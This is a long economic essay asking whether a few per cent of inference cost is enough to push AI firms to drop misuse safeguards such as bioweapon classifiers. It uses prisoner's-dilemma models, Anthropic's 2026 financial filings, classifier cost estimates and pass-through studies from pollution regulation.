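# Whether a small safeguard cost is enough to make AI firms drop their misuse safeguards

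## What does it mean for an AI firm to defect on a misuse safeguard?

Companies that sell access to large AI models try to stop customers from using those models to do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon. A misuse safeguard is anything a developer adds for that purpose, such as a filter on the model's answers or a check on who the customer is. The developer pays for these safeguards, but most of the people they protect are not its customers.

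In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the classifiers, or filters, Anthropic runs to block bioweapon-related output are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some of its models. Inference cost is the cost of the computing used to answer users rather than to train a model. Some rivals ran similar classifiers and some did not, and nothing required those that did to continue. Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma in which companies "defect and lower their costs by removing classifiers".

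Amodei's worry is about the future. He named no company that had removed a classifier to save money, and Anthropic, which already pays for its filters, would gain from a rule that made its rivals pay too. He could still be right, but 5% of inference cost is fairly small, and whether saving it would lead a firm to drop its filter depends on what else the firm would gain or risk.

### The safeguards and who pays for them

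*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts misuse safeguards by what they do. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn. For studying defection, it is more useful to sort safeguards by who bears the cost and how easily a firm can drop them.

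Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a softer version for work that could serve medicine or weapons, in which the model gives general explanations but withholds step-by-step detail. The developer's expense comes mostly once, during training, but legitimate biologists get vaguer answers. To undo the safeguard, a firm has to train the model again or release a version that never had the refusals. Companies have such versions internally. Anthropic used one, a "helpful-only" model, as the baseline when it measured how much its safeguards degraded the answers attackers got.

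A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model or probe that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's version checks both what the user types and what the model writes, in real time. The developer pays to run the classifier on every query, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with weapons, and customers are inconvenienced when it blocks a harmless request (a false positive). Because a classifier sits outside the model, a firm can change it without the expensive retraining that changing the model would require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that this is true of such external controls in general. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that some customers already use its models without the real-time classifiers, after manual vetting.

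Identity checks put most of the burden on the customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which some users give an outside firm a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, typically in under five minutes. When the checks arrived, TechRadar reported that some users objected more to handing over a passport than to the time it took. A firm that dropped the checks would save a little money and immediately please its customers.

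Account monitoring detects misuse after it happens. OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers, suspends accounts, and in egregious cases may notify the police. The firm pays for the staff and computing. Honest customers rarely notice the monitoring and would not notice its absence, so this is probably the easiest safeguard to weaken quietly, by employing fewer reviewers or checking a smaller sample of conversations.

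Amodei's 5% figure covers only the cost of the classifiers. It doesn't include the cost of paying staff to review accounts, or of losing customers who are wrongly flagged or asked for their passport.

### Four kinds of defection

The meaning of "defect" for AI firms comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). A company cooperates if it maintains some acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. For a single safeguard, four different acts count as defecting.

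Removing a safeguard is the clearest way to defect, and outsiders have some chance of catching it because they can send a request that used to be blocked and check whether it still is.

Weakening a safeguard is much harder to see than removing it. A firm can raise the score at which its classifier blocks a conversation, or switch to a smaller classifier, but engineers also make both changes for good reasons. Anthropic's 2025 report gives an example. The company had invited outsiders to attack an early set of classifiers and published how long they took to break through. It then disclosed that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and that it aimed for fewer false positives, so the deployed system might be less robust than those results implied. The disclosure was candid and is not evidence of bad faith, but a firm that wanted to cut corners could make the same two changes without disclosing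 them.

Other firms never install the safeguard. They break no promise, and there is no date when their protections got weaker, but they have the same cost advantage as a firm that removed one. For classifiers, this group includes developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer can't filter conversations on someone else's computer.

Relocating to avoid a safeguard only makes sense once a rule requires it. The firm moves its legal home or its operations to a country without that rule. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies could generally relocate easily, and warned that national rules might therefore lead countries to compete for these companies by offering laxer rules.

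The sign of defection is a fall in protection while the danger stays the same, so removing or loosening a safeguard is not always defection. Anthropic switched on its stricter protections for the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had established that the model needed them, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be less capable than feared. OpenAI gives vetted institutions more detailed biology answers while still blocking weapons content. Switching to a cheaper classifier that catches just as much misuse is an improvement.

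### When the prisoner's dilemma applies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff from cooperating alone. Since T is greater than R and P is greater than S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But since R is greater than P, both are worse off when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

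Here is a version for two AI firms, with invented numbers. Each cell gives Firm A's yearly change in profit, then Firm B's, as a percentage of revenue.

| | B keeps its safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguard** | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| **A drops it** | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

These figures rest on three assumptions. Dropping the safeguard saves a firm 2 points. A firm that drops it alone also takes 3 points of profit from its rival by winning customers. Each firm that drops it causes both firms an expected loss of 2 points, because a serious incident would turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. So a firm that drops the safeguard alone gets 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, and if both drop it, each gets 2 − 4 = −2.

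The last assumption matters more than it may seem. Take the shared loss away and mutual dropping pays each firm +2, which is better for both than keeping. Game theorists call that a deadlock. The firms have no dilemma in that case: they both want to drop, and the only loser is the public. The two games call for different politics. Firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds all of them, while firms in a deadlock should lobby against it. (Price competition could restore the dilemma, but only if the firms ended up cutting their prices by more than they had saved.)

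*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a story much like the table. Two firms negotiate an informal standard for preventing abuse, and each can enforce it or quietly loosen its safeguards. The firm narrating the story does best by loosening alone, partly because its rival's strictness still keeps many bad actors in check. That reason seems doubtful when the products are so similar, because a blocked attacker can open an account with the other firm in minutes. The loosened model would attract the attackers, and the firm that sold it would be blamed for any resulting scandal. Dropping a safeguard alone may therefore be riskier for a firm than dropping it when its rival does too.

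Firms can all drop their safeguards even if they don't have the same preferences. Suppose B would keep its safeguard as long as A did, but would rather drop it than be the only firm keeping one. If dropping is A's best move whatever B does, and B knows this, B drops too. One firm like A can be enough to make the others drop their safeguards, provided it is large enough to take customers from them.

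Real firms also interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that repeated games are easier to solve, because a firm that defects today can expect retaliation later, and that one-shot tables like the one above therefore tend to be too pessimistic. But a rival can only retaliate if it notices the defection, and it is unlikely to notice a quietly weakened classifier. Retaliation would also put the public at further risk, because the rival retaliates by dropping its own safeguard.

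A little experimental evidence suggests that people match each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, riskier kind. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The matching result is only loosely relevant to a firm deciding whether to save 5% of its inference cost, because it came from an exploratory analysis and the players were racing for speed, as firms are in formal models such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

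### The firm's calculation

The choice facing a single firm fits in one line. A firm that cares only about profit keeps its safeguard while

s + g < pF + r

The left side is the firm's gain from dropping the safeguard, where s is the cost saved and g is the profit from customers the firm wins or keeps as a result. The right side is the expected loss, where F is the penalty for dropping the safeguard, p is the chance that someone detects this and imposes the penalty, and r is the expected loss from liability, damaged reputation and incidents. Everything except p is a share of yearly revenue. Askell and colleagues discuss fines, liability and reputation as deterrents to underinvesting in safety. They treat firms that care only about profit as a deliberate worst case, since people who work at AI companies often care about the harm itself.

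Suppose a firm has revenue of $1 billion a year and spends $400 million on inference. A classifier that takes 5% of inference cost costs $20 million, or 2% of revenue, so s is 2. Let g be 3 and r be 2, as in the table. With no law in place, the left side is 5 and the right side is 2, so the firm drops its safeguard for a net gain of 3 points. A's two payoffs differ by the same 3 points in either column of the table, so in this example A's choice doesn't depend on whether it trusts B.

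If we add a penalty of 10% of revenue and a one-in-four chance of detection, pF is 2.5 and the right side rises to 4.5. The left side is 5, so the firm still drops the safeguard, but only narrowly. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the right side to 7, and the firm would keep the safeguard. Halving the cost of the classifier would also be enough, since s would fall to 1 and the left side to 4. Amodei says in a footnote that Anthropic will keep working on cheaper classifiers and that it may make sense for companies to share such advances.

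In this example, a cost of two points of revenue can be decisive only if the other terms nearly cancel. If many customers were leaving over false positives, g would be much larger than s, and the firm would have reason to drop the classifier even if it were free.

The inequality leaves out the 5 points in the table that B loses because of A's decision, 3 from lost customers and 2 from the shared risk of an incident. A has no reason to count this loss. It also has no reason to count the harm to everyone outside the industry, except for the part that A itself bears through r and F.

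### Why compare AI safeguards with pollution control?

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and pollution is the standard example. Amodei called the classifier problem "a classic negative externalities problem", and Askell and colleagues also used pollution as a parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more generally that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. This description fits both pollution and AI misuse.

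A misuse safeguard resembles a scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur from a power station's exhaust. A scrubber costs money every hour it runs, does nothing for the customer who buys the electricity, and has an off switch. Its owner can remove it, run it badly, never fit it, or build the next plant somewhere with laxer rules. An AI firm can defect on a safeguard in the same four ways, and there is a long record of what firms did when pollution control cost a few per cent.

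Evidence from steelworks may understate how readily AI firms would leave a country to avoid a rule, because an AI firm has no factory to move and can serve customers in one country from data centres in another. But moving would not exempt a firm from a rule that applies wherever its service is sold.

The harm is also rare and possibly catastrophic, unlike a chimney's pollution, which occurs every day and which an inspector can measure. Amodei worries about an attack that might never happen but could kill millions. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 safeguards report that nobody can yet estimate that risk with confidence. This makes r very hard to estimate, and there is reason to think it is too small. Askell and colleagues observe that a firm may give too little weight to the worst cases because it can't pay out more than it has. Suppose dropping the safeguard adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance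 of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, or 10% of revenue for the firm in the example. If that firm could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected liability is $1 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue.

AI products also change faster. A power station may run for decades with the scrubber it was built with, whereas AI developers replace their models within months and have to decide about safeguards each time. A firm can defect just by leaving the classifier off the next release. Costs can also shift between releases, so a figure from January 2026 may not hold for long. Legislation moves more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act. By the time he wrote it, he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe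 models.

Unlike a scrubber, which doesn't change the electricity a plant's customers receive, a classifier sometimes causes a model to refuse a customer's legitimate request. Pollution studies mostly measure the effect of s, so they provide much less evidence about g, which may be the larger term for an AI firm.

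## What do misuse safeguards cost an AI firm?

Anthropic's classifiers probably used computing worth between 0.2% and 2.7% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The range is wide because it is uncertain which generation of classifier was running and how much of Anthropic's computing bill went on answering users. Classifiers also have costs beyond computing, such as lost revenue from customers who leave after a classifier blocks them. These costs are harder to measure and may well be larger.

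### The 2025 classifiers

The first detailed figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe classifiers they trained at Anthropic on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Their prototype was impractical because it used classifiers as large as the model they guarded and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one classifier for what the user typed and another for the answer. It added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about one extra refusal in 260.

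The 23.7% overhead is an estimate from price lists. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges and found that the average one had 19,323 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and 607 tokens of output. They divided what Anthropic would charge for Haiku to read that text once more by what it would charge for the exchange on the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 97% of the tokens are input, so the overhead depends mostly on the ratio of the two models' input prices. If the guarded model cost twice as much to use, the same classifiers would add only about 12%. A classifier of a given size therefore adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a firm's cheap models than its expensive ones.

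Overhead is also not the same thing as a share of the total. If answering users costs $100 and the classifiers add $23.70, the classifiers account for 23.7/123.7 of the new total, or about 19%. Amodei gave his 5% as a share of total inference costs, so the 2025 figure to compare with it is 19%. (For small overheads the difference disappears. An overhead of 0.8% is also a share of 0.8%.)

### Why the 2026 classifiers are cheaper

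A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous generation and refuses 0.05% of production queries. The system took three steps to develop, and the first increased the computing it needed.

They first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the question. This caught more misuse, but it raised the cost by half because a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, now had to read the answers.

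Next they put a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much, in front of the large one. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. Fairly frequent false alarms were acceptable because they only sent the conversation to the large classifier and didn't block the user. The team also moved to a newer model for the large classifier and made the software around it more efficient. Together these changes cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

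The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. While a model writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text it is processing. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for how dangerous the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier.

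| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe's eightfold cost reduction in the table comes from two changes. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost, so replacing it with the probe, which is free, leaves 23%. Cutting the traffic that reaches the large classifier from 10% to 5.5% then lowers the cost to about 13% of the original.

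Almost all of the remaining cost comes from checking suspicious conversations a second time, which depends on the firm's customers. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a firm that sold mainly to laboratories would presumably send far more than 5.5% of its traffic to the second stage, and pay more.

Of the four systems Anthropic tested, the cheapest was also the hardest to break, so the saving did not come from weaker protection. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 2025 figure of 0.38%. Refusals fell by only about a third from the previous generation in the table, and they were slightly higher than in the two intermediate systems.

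### Where Amodei's 5% fits

If the previous generation cost as much as the January 2025 system, the new classifiers add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%) to the cost of inference. But those two earlier systems differed. The 2025 system used two Haiku classifiers, screened only for chemical weapons, and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The baseline in the 2026 paper paired one Haiku classifier with a smaller model, also screened for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had a much lower refusal rate.

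Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at about 1% on the traffic of a larger model, Claude Opus 4.0. As a rough check, dividing that 1% by 3.5% gives an overhead of 29% for the previous generation, or between 14% and 43% allowing for Anthropic's rounding. The 2025 figure is well inside that range, so 0.8% is probably about right.

Amodei gave a share about six times as high in the same month, most likely because his figure described older classifiers. Anthropic was still testing the probe system from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The classifiers then in service may have been the two-stage system without the probe, though this is a guess. At 27.8% of the previous generation's cost, that system would have added 6.6% to the cost of inference, making it 6.2% of the total, which is near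 Amodei's "close to 5%". Amodei also said that the figure applied to "some models", and the cheaper models would have had the highest shares. If the guess is right, his figure was about to go out of date when he published it.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, reports a higher figure, with safety reasoning taking as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The design resembles Anthropic's: small, fast classifiers pick out sensitive topics, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner reviews what they find. But OpenAI's system does much more than look for weapons, since it also screens images, videos and conversations about self-harm. Its first stage also selects everything about biology, so the larger model has to review many ordinary biology questions, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for signs of misuse. The 16% therefore doesn't imply that Amodei's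 5% was too low, but it does mean that a leading developer was willing, for some products, to devote about three times the share that worried him.

### The share of revenue

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. In the first six months of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Five per cent of that spending is $447 million, or 2.7% of revenue.

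That is a ceiling because, as the investment research firm Sacra points out, the computing bill covers more than inference. Training new models also takes a lot of computing. The research group Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2025, the previous year, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Inference was about 40% of the combined amount. These estimates fit reasonably well with the later filing. Sacra gives $4.381 billion of computing for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave $2.4 billion for the final quarter, when the company was growing fast.

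The table applies both classifier costs to the first half of 2026, once as if all the computing were inference and once with the 2025 split.

| Classifiers' share of inference cost | If all computing is inference | If 40% of computing is inference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Amodei) | $447 million, 2.7% of revenue | $179 million, 1.1% of revenue |
| 0.8% (probe system) | $74 million, 0.45% of revenue | $29 million, 0.18% of revenue |

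The 40% may be too low for 2026, because inference has to grow with sales and training doesn't. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was more than three times its revenue in all of 2025. But inference costs must have fallen relative to revenue, since at the 60% estimated for 2025 they would have come to $9.8 billion, more than the whole computing bill. The classifiers' share of revenue would also have fallen from 2025, when 5% of inference cost would have been 3% of revenue.

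The same cost looks much bigger when measured against profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Sacra puts that quarter's computing bill at $9.863 billion. Five per cent of that bill is $493 million, or 87% of the operating loss. If only 40% of the computing was inference, the classifiers would still have cost about a third as much as the company lost. A finance director trying to return the company to profit would notice a cost of that size, but would probably first notice the $5 billion of short-term computing, which Anthropic gave as the main reason for its lower margin.

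Building classifiers also costs money, but not much for a company this large. The 2026 paper has 29 authors. If all of them had worked on it full time for a year at $1 million each, that would have cost $29 million, or less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 to the outside testers who attacked its prototype. A developer with revenue of $100 million would find $29 million prohibitive, but a smaller firm wouldn't have to repeat all of the research because Anthropic has published its method.

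### What the computing is worth

These figures are based on what Anthropic paid for computing. A firm's gain from switching off a classifier depends on whether it has computing to spare.

Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of expensive short-term computing suggests that it was short of capacity. When a firm can't serve all the customers who want to pay, a classifier uses machines that could have been earning money. Freeing 5% of inference capacity would let the firm sell about 5% more. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that would have meant roughly $800 million of extra revenue, nearly twice the ceiling in the table. (This assumes that revenue rises in step with computing, which isn't true of customers who pay a flat monthly subscription.)

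A firm with idle machines, by contrast, would save almost nothing by switching off its classifiers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's computing contracts are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Rijo puts those commitments at $895.4 billion. If demand fell short of them, switching off the classifiers would free machines that Anthropic had already paid for and could not use.

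The same contracts make losing a customer more expensive. A firm that loses a customer normally saves the cost of serving them, but if it must pay for the computing anyway, its profit falls by nearly all of that customer's revenue.

### Blocked customers

One refusal in 2,000 queries is negligible for most customers, but refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles what the classifier is built to detect. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Suppose biologists send 1% of a firm's queries and receive all of its refusals. At an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifier would block one in 20 of their queries, and a biologist who sent 20 a day would average one refusal a day.

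The number of refusals also depends on how much the rules cover. The 0.38-point rise in 2025 came from rules about chemical weapons. When the same team applied its improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

A firm can reduce refusals by accepting weaker protection. The 2025 team first limited how many harmless test requests the system could block, then chose the settings that stopped the most attacks within those limits. Had it tolerated more refusals, it could have stopped more attacks with the same amount of computing. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic is an extreme case of this tradeoff. A low refusal rate therefore depends partly on good engineering and partly on how many customers the firm is willing to inconvenience.

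A firm would not have to lose many customers for the loss to exceed the cost of the computing. The probe system costs at most 0.45% of revenue. If each departing customer costs the firm all the revenue they bring in, losing customers who provide one dollar in every 220 of revenue would cost as much as the probe system. At the ceiling on Amodei's figure, those customers would have to provide one dollar in every 36.

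Whether Anthropic has lost that much business is unknown, but the company says that competitors have tried to win it. In October 2026 Amodei posted a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers from Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic has lost any contracts, and biologists are probably a small part of the market. Still, rivals would have little reason to mention the safeguards if no customers cared. The loss could also be larger than the number of biologists suggests, because a drug company that switched supplier over blocked biology questions might also switch for its programmers and office staff.

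### The delayed release of Mythos

Delaying a release may have set Anthropic back more than anything else on the list. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems against attack. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

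Leads in AI are short. Constantin notes that Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had first had Mythos about eight months earlier, and most customers couldn't buy it for half of that time.

No one can observe what Anthropic would have sold if it had released Mythos earlier, but its growth allows a rough estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and, from the half-year total, about $4.7 billion in the first. Revenue therefore grew by about 7% a week between the first and second quarters. If an earlier release had brought all of that growth forward by one week, half-year revenue would have been about $1.2 billion higher. On Sacra's figures, computing took 48% of revenue in the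 second quarter, so about $600 million of the extra revenue would have been left after computing costs. The classifiers cost at most $447 million over the same six months. A four-month delay could easily have set Anthropic's growth back by more than a week.

The delay could also have cost very little. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter when most customers had no access to Mythos for much of the time. If Anthropic was already short of computing capacity, it could not have served many more customers, whichever model they wanted. In that case the delay was cheap, but the classifiers were expensive because they used scarce capacity. Spare capacity would have made the delay expensive and the classifiers nearly free, so the two costs are unlikely to have been at the top of their ranges at the same time.

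Customers seem to respond quickly to model quality. Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with their rivals, although he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. This makes it more plausible that a lead of several months is worth more than a few per cent of inference cost.

Amodei has an interest in making these costs sound large. He posted the list in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI during a backlash over a leaked AI safety bill from Anthropic, when a record of sacrifices was a useful defence. Five days later Anthropic filed its prospectus, where it had reason to make the same costs sound small. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

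The release dates are more reliable than the explanation for them. A firm short of computing power has another reason to delay a new model, so safety may not have been the only cause. The remark about rivals' sales pitches is easier to believe, because a chief executive about to sell shares has little reason to invent a weakness in the product.

Anthropic may also be unusually willing to accept such delays. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and most companies have no such duty.

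A firm deciding whether to drop its safeguards has to consider which of these costs it would recover. Switching off a classifier frees computing the same day. Some of the biologists the classifier had blocked would return, but others would have signed contracts with a competitor by then. The firm cannot recover the months that Mythos spent in limited release, and can only avoid the next delay by selling its next model before that model's safeguards are ready.

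## Does price competition make a cost of a few per cent decisive?

A safeguard that costs 3% of revenue could lose a firm all its customers or only a small part of its profit, depending on how similar its product is to its rivals'. Anthropic's classifiers cost at most 2.7% of revenue in early 2026. AI models differ enough that a 3% price cut would move few customers between the leading developers. Price competition is probably fiercest among the companies that host open-weight models, because many of them sell the same model.

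### Two firms and a 3% cost

Suppose two firms sell an identical service and have 100 customers each. Serving a customer costs $100, of which $3 pays for a safeguard. The firms undercut each other until the price is $100 and neither makes a profit, which economists call Bertrand competition. If Firm A then drops its safeguard, its cost falls to $97 per customer, so it can charge $99.99, take all 200 customers and make about $600. Firm B can't match that price without losing money. Even a 1% saving would win Firm A every customer, though its profit would be only about $200.

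Now suppose the services differ and customers have preferences between them. Each firm again has 100 customers and a $3 safeguard, but it charges $100 for a service that costs $60 to provide, including the safeguard. A firm that raises its price by a dollar loses 2.5 customers, of whom 1.5 go to the rival and one stops buying. With these numbers, $100 is the most profitable price for both. If A drops its safeguard, it does best by cutting its price to $98.35, and B responds by cutting to $99.51. A ends up with 103 customers and B with 99.

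| Profit | Identical services | Different services |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | A $0, B $0 | A $4,000, B $4,000 |
| Only A drops it | A $600, B $0 | A $4,275, B $3,902 |
| Both drop it | A $0, B $0 | A $4,173, B $4,173 |

A gains by dropping the safeguard whether the two services are identical or different, so selling a distinctive product doesn't remove the incentive. But B has to drop its safeguard too or leave the market only if the services are identical. If they are different, B can keep its safeguard and still make $3,902, though it would make $271 more by dropping it.

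When both firms drop the safeguard and their services are identical, the price falls to $97 and customers get the whole saving. If their services differ, the firms keep some of the saving and are better off than when both had the safeguard. Unless these firms fear a penalty or a serious incident, they are in a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Costs that every rival bears

It also matters whether a firm's rivals pay for safeguards. Suppose, with the same numbers, that neither firm has a safeguard and a law then requires both to install one. If the firms sell identical services, the price rises from $97 to $100, so pass-through, the share of the cost added to the price, is 100%. If their services differ, both prices rise by $2.14, a pass-through of 71%, and each firm loses $173 in profit.

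If only B installs the safeguard, it can't raise its price if its service is identical to A's. If the services differ, B can raise its price by $1.65 but loses $271, over 50% more than under the law. Some of B's customers would switch to A rather than pay more. When A has the same cost, it raises its price too, so switching saves them less.

Studies of energy and carbon costs find that firms pass on most of a cost their rivals share. Fabra and Reguant (2014), in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, found that Spanish generators passed on almost all of their carbon emissions costs. The generators had little reason to absorb these costs, because they sold electricity in frequent auctions to buyers who barely reduced their use when the price rose. Prices rose even though the generators had received carbon permits for free, because a generator that used a permit gave up the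 chance to sell it. According to UC3M's *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, the generators made a windfall profit equal to 80% of their emissions costs.

Pass-through was lower in manufacturing. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, studied plants that made boxes, bread, cement, concrete, petrol and plywood between 1972 and 1997. They used the fact that when coal prices rise, for example, electricity prices rise most in states that burn a lot of coal. When higher energy prices raised the cost of making a product by $1, its price rose by about 70 cents. Consumers bore between 25% and 75% of the total burden, depending on the industry, and firms bore the rest.

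At 70% pass-through, an AI firm whose safeguard cost 2.7% of revenue would absorb about 0.8% of revenue if all its rivals had the same cost. This is only a rough guide, because Ganapati and colleagues warn against applying their exact figures to present policies, and they studied standardised goods and changes in fuel prices rather than new rules. Both studies covered costs that many rivals faced at once, so they support the claim that firms pass on shared costs but don't measure how much a firm loses when it bears a cost alone.

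A rule can even make established firms richer if it mainly raises the cost of entering the market. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American cement makers before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Existing plants had to get operating permits, and new plants also had to go through certification. The government took 12 years to settle the new emission standards, so the cost of producing a ton of cement did not change. Ryan estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, to $223 million. Fifteen firms entered local markets in the decade before 1990, but only four in the decade after.

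Ryan then simulated a typical local market with two established firms, first with the old entry costs and then with the new ones. With the new costs, fewer competitors entered, prices were about 1.4% higher, and the largest firm's profit was 6% higher. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors more than half as large as the estimates themselves. Ryan's estimate of the rise in entry costs, about $40 million, is also several times the $5 million to $10 million that the industry expected certification to add.

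The cost of running a classifier rises with the number of queries, as a cement maker's fuel bill rises with the tons it produces. Developing a classifier and paying outsiders to test it are closer to entry costs. A rule that required every firm to do both could therefore benefit an established AI firm, which would already have paid for development. But high transport costs protect local cement producers, while an AI firm has no such protection from foreign competitors that the rule doesn't cover.

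### How customers choose between AI models

Leading AI developers charge much more than it costs them to answer their users. Anthropic's computing, including training, cost 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so its margin over the cost of inference was at least 45%, before other costs of serving customers. A developer needs a margin like this to pay for training, and could not survive long if competition pushed its price down to the cost of inference.

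Customers also seem to care less about price than about what a model can do. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of code. It estimates that a 1% price cut raises a model's use by about 0.7%, so a 3% cut would raise use by about 2% and reduce the firm's revenue. These buyers are probably more price-sensitive than most, because the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts.

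The 0.7 estimate is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues had no experiment in which prices changed for reasons unrelated to quality. If the more expensive models also had advantages that their controls missed, customers would look less sensitive to price than they are. If customers were as insensitive as the estimate implies, firms could also make more money by raising prices, yet price rises are rare. Zhang and colleagues mention two, both on popular models that had launched at promotional prices.

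Anthropic's margin gives another estimate of the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales would rise after a 1% price cut. A firm that sets its price to maximise immediate profit has a margin equal to one divided by this elasticity. A margin of 45% implies an elasticity of 2.2, and a higher margin implies a lower elasticity. At 2.2, a 3% price cut would increase sales by about 7%. The example with different services assumed slightly stronger price competition, with an elasticity of 2.5.

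Small differences in capability matter more than small differences in price. Zhang and colleagues measured capability from benchmark scores and estimated that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. The average capability of the models that customers use rises by roughly one standard deviation a year. On those figures, a 3% price cut attracts as many customers as three days of progress, or about nine days if the elasticity is 2.2.

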